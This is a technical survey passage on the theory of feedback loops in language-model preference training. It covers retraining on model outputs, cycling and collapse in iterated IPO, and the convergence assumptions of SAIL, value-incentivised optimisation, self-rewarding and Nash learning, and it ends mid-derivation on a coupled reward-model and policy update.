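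Deploying a model takes a lot of resources, so fewer deployments are better. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number needed to about d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the largest improvement that may still be possible in hindsight. For ten parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is around 46 deployments, compared with around 10,000 under the general regret-based guarantee, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better when ε is small.

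The existence proof starts from the fact that a challenger model offers no improvement if the developer has deployed that same model. For convex losses, the minimax theorem lets one swap the order in which the challenger and the deployed model are chosen, so there is a single mixture of models on which every challenger offers almost no improvement. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model, so the developer doesn't need to randomise.

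These results are hard to apply to language models. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives billions of deployments. The claim that stable mixtures always exist also depends on convexity, since Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss where, for every mixture, some model chosen in hindsight has a loss at least 0.25 lower.

### Independent data as an anchor

A more practical remedy is to include data that the model has not influenced. In the earlier loop with a sensitivity of 1.2, for example, part of each survey could go to people who have never used the model and still want a length of 1.

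| Share of new people | Factor on the distance per round | Length at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | never |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 1.3 |

The loop converges for any share above one sixth, but the share must be far larger for it to converge anywhere near what new people want. A developer who checked only for convergence would accept 2,500-word answers.

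Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds a more favourable case in language models that train on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. The model-written text only repeats what the current model already does, so only the real text changes the model. If the share of model-written text is m, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real text by m. With any fixed share of real text, the model therefore converges to exactly the distribution of the real text. With 90% model-written text, the gap falls to about 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. The share of real text can even shrink over time, as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite. This is the first Robbins–Monro condition, with the share of real text as the step size.

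If developers keep all the data in one growing pool instead of training only on the latest mixture, each new batch of real text is a smaller part of the whole, and convergence slows from exponential to polynomial. With 10% real text in every addition, cutting the gap to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds with the growing pool, compared with 22 rounds using only the latest mixture. Both calculations assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

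Hardt also shows that a penalty on the size of θ can stabilise arbitrarily strong influence, though it changes where the loop settles. Suppose people at first want 1 unit of detail and 2 of humour, the sensitivity is 1.2 for both, and developers add 0.5θ² to the squared error for each. The loop settles at 3.3 and 6.7, which preserves the original ratio but not the amounts. That is enough if only the ranking matters, but the ratio is preserved because the sensitivities are equal. If the sensitivity for humour is only 0.2, the loop settles at 3.3 units of detail and 1.5 of humour, and the order reverses.

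In this linear model, developers can use three successive versions to calculate what people wanted before the model influenced them, even while the loop diverges. If the lengths are 0, 1 and 2.2, the second change is 1.2 times the first, so the sensitivity is 1.2 and the original wish is 2.2 − 1.2 × 1 = 1. The calculation fails if people's wishes also drift for other reasons, because developers cannot separate that drift from the model's influence using only two changes.

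### Training on outputs that people pick

Users can shape a model without labelling anything. An image generator typically shows four pictures, the user keeps one, the kept pictures end up online, and a later model trains on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop, assuming that users choose among K outputs by a generalised Bradley–Terry rule.

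When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is its hidden score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the policy is the one RLHF would reach with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. No one chooses this penalty, and it weakens with each round. In the stain-removal example, the hot wash scores one point more than cold water, so its share rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% in three rounds, and to over 99.99% in ten. With only two outputs to choose from, its share rises more slowly, to 62%, 72% and 82% in the first three rounds.

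Ferbach and colleagues prove that training only on selected outputs drives the expected reward to the highest level available in the first model and the reward's variance to zero. Adding reference data in every round keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the reference. If half of the training data came from the original even split, the hot wash would settle at 67%. In the paper's image experiments, the procedure also amplified the biases of the reward used to select outputs.

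When a model is retrained on its own outputs, what it learns depends on how those outputs are selected. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* used a program to check whether each plan worked and kept only the valid ones. After five rounds, a model with four billion parameters solved about three times as many tasks as before in two planning domains and five times as many in a third. If users selected the outputs instead and preferred confident advice, the same process would reinforce confidence even when the advice was wrong.

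The outcome is harder to steer when more than one party selects the outputs. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) let a model's owner filter the outputs first and the public second. They prove that no repeated Bradley–Terry curation can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on its starting point. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), several models train on each other's outputs, and their interaction can reverse the effect of well-meant curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) develops attacks that keep a model retrained on its own curated outputs from aligning with users' preferences.

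Most of this work assumes that users' preferences are fixed, as Ferbach and colleagues do. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the model's outputs change the preferences by which users select the next outputs. This combines the retraining loop with the one about answer lengths.

### Repeated preference optimisation

Developers who run preference training in rounds must choose whose answers people compare and which model the KL penalty refers to. The theory so far has treated these choices separately, but *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one update. It studies identity preference optimisation (IPO), which resembles DPO but does not assume Bradley–Terry scores. IPO rewards an answer directly for its chance of beating a sampled answer, and subtracts the usual KL penalty.

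Let P(i, j) be the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P(i,j)\,\mu_t(j)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

The parameter λ is the share of the answers people compare that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source π₀. The parameter α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 the current policy replaces it in every round. β is again the weight of the KL penalty. People's preferences do not change here, and there is no separate reward model to retrain, but the policy still affects its own training data because it supplies some of the answers people compare.

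Even in a single round, the ranking can depend on how often each answer is sampled. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A is the overall winner because most people prefer it to each of the other answers. But if the three answers are sampled equally often, A's average chance of winning is 57% and B's is 60%, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as one half, so IPO ranks B first. If C makes up only 10% of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first with 56% to B's 50%. Chen and colleagues prove that for any given set of preferences with an overall winner, some sampling distribution ranks that winner first, but no single distribution does so for all such sets.

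### A cycle of three answers

Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each 90% of the time. An even split among the three answers is a fixed point, because every answer then wins half of its comparisons. Linearising the update shows whether the loop returns to that split after a small disturbance.

Near the even split, the disturbance in the next round has two parts. Following the reference policy preserves a fraction α of the old disturbance. The comparisons add a second part at right angles to the first, because extra probability on one answer helps the answer that beats it and hurts the answer it beats. If the preferences are ½ + a, this part is aλ/(√3β) times as long as the old disturbance. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the length of the disturbance by

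$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}}$$

The even split is stable when this factor is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. Chen and colleagues prove the same instability condition, writing β for what is 1/β here. With 90% preferences, a is 0.4. If the reference policy is fixed and all samples come from the current policy, stability requires their β to be below √3/0.4, or about 4.3, so the KL coefficient must exceed 0.23.

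| Refresh of the reference (α) | Own samples (λ) | KL price needed for stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | above 0.12 |
| 0 | 100% | above 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 100% | above 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 100% | above 0.53 |
| 1 | any share above zero | no price is enough |

With a fully refreshed reference, the factor is above 1 for every β, so disturbances grow each round. At β = 0.5, they double about every seven rounds. Raising β to 10 slows their growth to 0.03% per round.

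The next table shows the results of repeating the full update with a fixed, uniform reference policy and a KL coefficient of 0.1, which is below the threshold. All samples come from the current policy. Percentages are rounded.

| Round | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 2% |
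| 5 | 2% | 0% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 7 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

From round 4 on, each version gives nearly all its probability to one answer, people compare mostly copies of that answer, and the next version switches to whatever beats it. Averaged over three rounds, each answer gets a third of the probability. Pooling successive versions in an evaluation would therefore make the policy look balanced, even though each version that users saw strongly favored one answer. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training from the same starting point comes within 0.2 percentage points of an even split after five rounds.

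A cycle with 90% majorities is an extreme case. If every person ranks the three answers consistently and the cycle comes only from disagreement between people, each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. At two thirds, the required penalty falls to about 0.10. Stronger cycles occur only if some people contradict themselves, perhaps because they judge one pair by accuracy and the next by tone.

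Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges from any starting policy, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1$$

where the norm measures how strongly the preferences as a whole depart from even splits. For the 90% cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, this requires a price above 0.35. Between 0.23 and 0.35, the loop returns to the even split from nearby, but the theorem says nothing about distant starts. For many answers the guarantee becomes expensive. The version that holds for every possible set of preferences among 1,000 answers needs a price of about 250, and since chances of winning lie between 0 and 1, a policy with that penalty would barely learn anything. A cheaper version applies if each answer has clear preferences against only a few others.

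### Collapse when people agree on the order

Chen and colleagues' second negative result applies even when preferences contain no cycles. It assumes that answers have a consistent ranking and that the top answer beats lower-ranked answers at least as often as higher-ranked ones, which is always true of Bradley–Terry preferences. If the reference policy follows the current one completely, then after some point the policy's entropy, a measure of its diversity, falls in every round, and all probability goes to the top answer.

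In the stain-removal example, with a 73% preference and a KL coefficient of 0.5, a policy trained against a fixed reference gives the more popular answer 61% of the time. If the reference moves 90% of the way to the current policy each round, that share can reach 99%, because each round preserves most of the advantage gained before. If the policy fully replaces the reference each round, the probability of the less popular answer approaches zero, even though 27% of choices favored it. A partly fixed reference prevents full collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to it as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. Starting from a more diverse reference does not solve the problem, because the repeated updates outweigh the initial diversity.

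Chen and colleagues tested both results with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They built tables of preferences among four responses, 118 with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order, and ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each. Oscillations grew on average as α and λ/β increased, and in the consistently ordered tables these increases drove the entropy close to zero. When α and λ/β were large, the strength of the oscillations varied a lot between tables, as expected given that the theorem covers only one kind of cycle.

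These runs iterate the formula on tables of probabilities and do not train a language model. The construction also makes cycles more likely because it picks a quality at random for every pair, so one pair may be compared on helpfulness and the next on brevity. We don't yet know how often real annotators produce cycles strong enough to matter. Chen and colleagues derive the same qualitative behaviour for DPO, both oscillation and collapse, so switching between these two methods does not remove the problem. The settings that help are a larger KL penalty, a reference policy that stays at least partly fixed, and comparison answers from outside the current policy. Methods that search directly for an equilibrium between competing policies treat cycles differently, and their guarantees depend on other assumptions.

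## What convergence theorems for online preference training assume

Iterated IPO can cycle or collapse when its reference policy follows the current policy too closely. Researchers have proved that other forms of online preference training converge, each under its own assumptions about the model, the penalty and the data. The four results below cover gradient ascent on a single objective, exploration, models that score their own answers, and games between policies.

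### An objective that depends on its own data

SAIL, short for self-improving alignment, trains a policy online without a separate reward model. The policy generates two answers to a prompt, a person picks one, and training makes that choice more likely under the DPO formula. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

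where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, π₀ the starting policy and σ the Bradley–Terry curve. Both answers come from the current policy, so changing the parameters θ changes the predicted choices and also the pairs that people compare.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study gradient ascent on this objective using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

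$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\left(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)\right)$$

Here θ* is the maximiser of J and μ is a positive constant. Under this condition the slope can be small only near the maximum, so there are no plateaus or false peaks where training could stall. If the slope also changes by at most L for each unit that θ moves, a step of size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). The PL condition implies that this gain is at least μ/L of the remaining gap between J(θ) and J(θ*). If μ/L is 0.1, the gap falls below 1% of its original size in 44 steps.

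The theorem assumes a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights that stay within a distance B of their starting values. It also assumes a lower bound on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to the weights. For two answers whose features differ by one unit, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the answers. This is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and about 0.0001 when one has a probability of 99.99%. The bound therefore excludes policies that give one answer nearly all the probability.

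For a fixed set of pairs, the log-likelihood of a log-linear policy is concave, so it has no false peaks. SAIL's moving pairs add other curvature terms. Wu and colleagues bound the total downward curvature from below by a positive multiple of

$$\log\left(2 + e^{2x} + e^{-2x}\right) - e^{2x}, \qquad x = \beta B$$

This expression is 0.39 at x = 0 and falls to zero at about x = 0.174, so the theorem guarantees the PL condition only below that value. The region is small. The features of two answers differ by at most 2, so a policy in this region implies a score gap of at most 0.35, which corresponds to a 59% preference.

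Even this local guarantee rests on a sign error. The proof sketch treats one curvature term as negative, but the final bound adds it as a positive quantity. As a result, J can fail to be concave even when x is small. Suppose there are two answers, people prefer answer A 73% of the time, the starting policy chooses A 20% of the time, and β is 0.5, so that x is only 0.05. Raising the log-odds of A by 0.1 increases J by 0.0038, while lowering them by 0.1 decreases J by only 0.0036. A concave objective would gain no more than it loses.

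The proposed remedy, SAIL-RevKL, still works. It subtracts γ KL(π_ref‖π_θ) from the objective, a KL penalty with the two policies in the opposite order from usual. For a log-linear policy, the curvature of this penalty is the Fisher information, which stays above a positive constant under the premises. The original objective's curvature is bounded on a bounded set of weights, so a large enough γ makes the whole objective strongly concave, which implies the PL condition. In the two-answer example, a γ just above 0.15 is enough at the starting point.

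The published formula requires a γ above 20 when βB is 1. The language-model experiments that list their settings used values from 0.001 to 0.1. By the same formula, even 0.1 extends the guaranteed region only from 0.174 to 0.184. The penalty still helped in practice. In the experiment closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of each model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5% with SAIL to 13% with γ at 0.1.

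### Local and global rates

Wu and colleagues prove a local and a global convergence result. In the local result, about 1/ε² comparisons bring the average squared slope down to ε. This guarantees an almost flat point, which need not be near the maximum. A version of the local result covers the original SAIL and any differentiable policy, including a neural network. In the global result, which needs the PL condition, about (1/ε) log(1/ε) comparisons bring the objective within ε of its maximum. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because ε is a squared slope in the local result and the gap between the objective and its maximum in the global one. Both results use batches of about 1/ε comparisons per step to lower the noise floor that a fixed step size leaves.

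The main text's version of the global theorem guarantees convergence only when L/μ is less than 1.618, which requires the curvature to be almost the same in every direction. The theorem multiplies the gap at each step by (L/μ)(1 − 2ημ + η²L²), where η is the step size, and no step size brings this factor below 1 when L/μ is larger. A theorem in the appendix avoids this restriction by tracking the squared distance to the maximum, which can shrink to 1 − (μ/L)² times its previous value at each step. When L/μ is 10, that is a 1% reduction per step.

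The policy that maximises J also differs from the usual RLHF optimum. In the stain-removal example, where 73% of users prefer the hot wash and β is 0.5, RLHF and DPO produce a performatively stable policy that recommends the hot wash 88% of the time. The performatively optimal policy, which maximises J, recommends it about 76% of the time. Sampling the same answer twice lowers J because nobody can predict the choice between identical answers better than chance, so the optimal policy varies its answers more.

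The global theorem also assumes gradients that are correct on average for J. The listed algorithm only differentiates the loss on the sampled pairs, which omits the effect of θ on which pairs the policy samples. Without the added penalty, this shortcut leads to 88% instead of the maximum of J, though the policy mostly recommends the hot wash in both cases.

### Exploration, coverage and regret

When a training loop samples only from its current policy, its data are mostly about answers the policy already gives. If an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million, people may never compare it with another answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that online DPO can take exponentially many rounds to find such an answer when β is small. The data then have poor coverage, meaning they include few of the answers a good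 policy would give. The remedy is exploration, as it was for the data-centre repairs.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add exploration to the online form of DPO. In each round, the policy generates two answers, a person compares them, and training fits a reward function r to all comparisons so far by minimising

$$\ell(r) - \alpha J^\star(r)$$

where ℓ is the usual preference loss and J*(r) is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if r were correct. When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the second term selects the one that promises most. The next policy gives more probability to the promising answers, and new comparisons show whether they are as good as predicted. This principle is called optimism under uncertainty.

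Bradley–Terry comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so training could raise J* without limit by adding the same number to every score. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average score to be zero under a fixed calibration policy. The bonus then becomes a single extra term in the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the calibration policy's answers. The method doesn't require estimating a neural network's uncertainty, which is the hard part of most exploration methods.

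The theorem bounds the regret, or total shortfall, over T rounds. As Chen and colleagues present it in their monograph on reinforcement learning, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

$$e^{\,2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}\sqrt{K d T}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The true reward must be a weighted sum of d known features, r_max limits the size of the weights, and K is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the calibration policy and under the reference policy. K measures coverage: if the calibration policy gives 10% to an answer that the reference gives 0.001%, K is at least 10,000 and the bound is 100 times larger than with K = 1.

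The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. Let r* be the true reward and π_t the best policy for the current estimate r_t. Then

$$J^\star(r^*) - J(r^*,\pi_t) = \left[J^\star(r^*) - J^\star(r_t)\right] + \left[J(r_t,\pi_t) - J(r^*,\pi_t)\right]$$

1. Because r_t minimises ℓ − αJ*, the first bracket is at most (ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r_t))/α. It is positive only if r_t fits the recorded choices better than the truth does, and chance allows only a limited advantage of that kind.
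2. The second bracket measures how much r_t overrates the answers that π_t gives. People compare those answers next, which corrects large errors, and with d features there are only about d independent ways to be wrong.

Since the total grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The exponential factor determines whether this rate is useful. With r_max = 1, K = 1 and 100 features, bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.1 takes about 30 million comparisons at β = 0.5 and about 260 trillion at β = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of the factor comes from labels carrying little information when the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat. The rest comes from the fact that a policy with a weak KL penalty may almost stop producing the calibration answers, so comparisons no longer connect its own answers to that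 baseline.

Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan that calibrates with the current policy and draws one answer from it and one from the previous policy. For a simplified problem with finitely many answers, the regret grows like T raised to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), without the exponential factor. At β = 0.5, the power is 0.6, so halving the average regret takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons.

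As with stable mixtures, low regret does not guarantee that the latest policy performs well. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but it allows a shortfall of 1 in each of the last 100 rounds. The bound also assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, which rules out systematic errors in the comparisons.

### A model that scores its own answers

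Self-rewarding training replaces the human judge with the model itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. In each round, the current model generates n pairs of answers, and a DPO-style regression fits the next model to the difference in reward within each pair, using the current model as the reference policy.

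With unlimited data, the update has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The update makes probable answers more probable without changing their order. If a model gives the hot wash a probability of 60% and cold water 40%, and β is 1, the hot wash rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The theorem requires β to be at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, β could be 0.01, and a single exact update would then raise the probability of the hot wash to almost 100%.

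This process can still improve accuracy. Suppose each prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time on 70% of the prompts and 40% of the time on the rest. Its sampled answers are correct 54% of the time overall. After sharpening, it always gives the answer that was originally more likely, which is correct on 70% of the prompts. Its answers to the other 30% are now always wrong, and further rounds cannot correct them.

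Fu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a round by the policy condition number, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's top answer:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most probable answers to two equally common prompts have probabilities of 50% and 10%, κ is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Long texts make κ much larger. If each token in the most probable 100-token answer has a 90% chance, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, and κ is about 38,000.

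Their lower bound concerns a single round. For any self-rewarding algorithm, there is a hard case in which the share of prompts where the new model gives its own top answer at most 50% is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate models. When n is no larger than κ₀ log|Π|, no algorithm can reliably make the model confident in one round.

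For T rounds, they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts where the final model gives its top answer at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

$$\frac{1}{m\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here c is the lowest probability of the top answer across all prompts and rounds, and m is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the set of candidate models includes the ideal update. The influence of the starting model, κ₀, decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues use this to explain why self-rewarding works. They argue that early rounds stabilise a poor model and later ones learn efficiently.

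The definition of c undermines that explanation. It includes the starting model, so every top answer begins with a probability of at least c, and κ₀ is at most 1/c. The decaying term is therefore never larger than the one that remains, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. Because cκ₀ is at most 1, the formula for the number of rounds needed for the starting model's influence to fade, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), is never positive.

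The same problem affects the contraction in the proof. Fu and colleagues show that each round's condition number satisfies

$$\kappa_t \le M + A\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}}, \qquad M = 1 + \frac{1}{c}$$

where A shrinks as n grows. The right-hand side has a fixed point U, and its slope there is A/(2√U), which is less than one half. Repeating the update from above U therefore brings the bound down towards U exponentially fast. But U is larger than M, and M is larger than 1/c, so the proof ends with a weaker limit on κ than its premise already provides.

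The remaining guarantee essentially covers one round and is of the order of 1/(mδ√(nc)). If c is 0.1, m is 0.5 and n is a million, the model gives its top answer a probability of 90% or less on at most about 6% of prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100-token answers like those above, c is below 0.00003, and the bound exceeds 100%. The theorem therefore guarantees least for diffuse starting models, whose improvement it is meant to explain. Since the loop uses no human judgement, the model's greater confidence need not reflect what people want.

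### Preferences that no single score fits

The first two theorems treat the comparisons as evidence about scores or about how well a policy predicts choices. When most people prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, no scores can reproduce all three majorities. There may also be no Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium instead, as other recent work does.

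Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, treats training as a game between two policies. Each tries to produce the answer that people prefer, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π₁ to one from π₂. The first policy maximises this probability and the second minimises it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so when the penalty weight β is positive, both players have the same unique equilibrium policy, π*. Without the penalty, people prefer an equilibrium policy's answers to any other policy's at least half the time. The duality gap of a policy π measures how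 far it is from equilibrium. It compares the best result an opponent could get against π with the equilibrium result, for both players.

An equilibrium can favor an answer that doesn't have the highest average score. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 90% of the time, 2 to 3 60% of the time, and 3 to 1 60% of the time. The equilibrium without a penalty chooses answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/6 each and answer 3 with probability 2/3. Answer 1 has the best average result against the other two, 65%, compared with 50% for answer 3. But a policy that always gave answer 1 would lose to one that always gave answer 3. The mathematics doesn't settle whether people would want the equilibrium more than the highest average.

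### Why averages converge while the latest policy cycles

A standard way to look for an equilibrium is to let a policy play against itself and raise the probability of answers that beat it. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηP), where P is its chance of beating the current policy. This method has low regret, meaning that over T rounds no fixed answer would have won much more than half of its comparisons with the successive policies. Let ε be the largest amount by which any answer's average chance of winning over those rounds exceeds one half.

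$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) = P(y \succ \bar\pi) \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

The equality holds because the chance of winning is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so playing against each policy in turn gives the same average win rate as playing against their average, π̄. No answer beats π̄ by more than ε, which makes π̄ an approximate equilibrium, but the proof does not show that the latest policy is one.

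In the cycle with 90% majorities, the latest policy spirals away from the equilibrium, which is an even split. The update is the same as iterated IPO with a fully refreshed reference, and it pushes the policy around the equilibrium but never back towards it. With η at 0.1, a small displacement doubles about every 2,600 rounds, and smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. Using the average policy would again mean choosing old versions at random to serve, since averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their probabilities.

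A fixed reference policy supplies the missing inward pull. Adding the KL penalty to the same update gives a form of mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

For a three-answer cycle with preferences of ½ + a and an even reference policy, each round multiplies a small displacement by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\beta)^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2}{3}}$$

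The inward pull is proportional to η and the outward drift of the squared distance is proportional to η², so a small enough step gives last-iterate convergence for any positive β. Iterated IPO with a fixed reference is the special case η = 1/β, so it needed a penalty above 0.23 in this cycle. The next table uses 90% majorities.

| KL penalty β | Largest stable step η | Rounds to shrink a small displacement 1,000-fold at the best step |
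|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 7,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 740,000 |

A weak penalty keeps the regularised equilibrium close to that of the original game but slows convergence to it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the regularised equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best.

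Preferences with weaker cycles allow faster convergence. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) divides preferences into a part that scores can explain and a remainder that they cannot. It proves that a mirror-descent algorithm converges geometrically, at a rate that depends on the size of the remainder rather than on the strength of preferences as a whole. If the inputs are log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, the remainder is zero. The step size must match the size of the remainder, which can be hard to compute exactly when there are many possible answers. When the remainder is small, the first round of a simpler update closely matches ordinary RLHF on each answer's average preference, and the second round captures most of the correction for cycles.

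Some methods do not use the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves a convergence guarantee for optimistic multiplicative weights, which adjusts each step by predicting that the opponent's next move will resemble its last. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) takes a more general approach, reducing last-iterate convergence to average-iterate convergence.

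### Learning the game from comparisons

Most of these convergence results assume that the algorithm knows every preference probability. Nan and colleagues point out that a real loop must estimate them from comparisons of answers that it chose to sample. They construct a game in which standard iterative Nash training fails with probability at least 1 − δ, in the sense that the duality gap stays above a constant in every round, as long as

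$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where n is the number of samples per round. At β = 0.1, the right-hand side is at most about 12, so the result hardly restricts anything. At β = 0.01, it allows a 90% chance of failure even after 1.8 billion samples. Mirror descent on the known game converges at this β, so the failure comes from missing data.

Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, trains a second policy to find opponents in poorly covered parts of the game and collects comparisons against them. It also adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent answers, which stabilises the update. With these changes, the regret bound no longer grows exponentially in 1/β. The bound assumes that a finite set of candidate policies contains the equilibrium and nearly every mirror-descent update, and that the ratios between the candidates' probabilities are limited.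 Nan and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a practical variant that approximates the search for opponents. This variant outperformed the RLHF and Nash-learning methods they compared it with, but the theorem does not cover the approximation.

The table sets the premises of the four theorems side by side. The last column refers to regularised mirror descent with known preferences.

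| | SAIL-RevKL | Value-incentivised optimisation | Self-rewarding training | Regularised Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Log-linear policy with bounded weights | Reward linear in d known features, with bounded weights | Candidate set contains the ideal update | Any probabilities over the answers |
| Preferences | Fixed, need not fit Bradley–Terry | Fixed, fit Bradley–Terry | None used | Fixed and known, may contain cycles |
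| Coverage or confidence | Fisher information above a positive floor | Reference policy covers the calibration answers | Top answer above c and ahead by m in every round | Reference policy gives every answer some probability |
| Penalty and step size | γ large enough, step small enough | Any positive β, but the bound is exponential in 1/β | β at most of the order of 1/√n | Any positive β, step small enough |
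| Noise | Gradients correct on average, with bounded variance | Independent random choices | Sampling error only | None |
| What the theorem guarantees | Latest policy nears the maximum of the penalised objective | Average regret shrinks | Latest model is confident in its own top answer | Latest policy nears the regularised equilibrium |

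## A reward model and a policy learning together

Each theorem in the last section covers a single policy, because the feedback comes directly from comparisons or from the model itself. In RLHF with repeated rounds, a reward model and a policy both change, and each affects what the other trains on. Proving that the reward model converges for any fixed policy and that the policy converges for any fixed scores does not prove that the pair converges.

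### Two errors that feed each other

Let e be the reward model's error and p the policy's distance from the best policy. Suppose that a round of training alone would cut e to 60% of its size and p to 70%. But unfamiliar answers from a poor policy make the reward model less accurate, and wrong scores push the policy the wrong way. So each error also adds a share k of itself to the other:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.6\,e_t + k\,p_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = k\,e_t + 0.7\,p_t$$

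With k = 0.3, both errors still shrink to zero, though slowly. With k = 0.4, both eventually grow by about 5% per round, although each process would still converge quickly on its own.

To find where this changes, write the shares as a, b, c and d:

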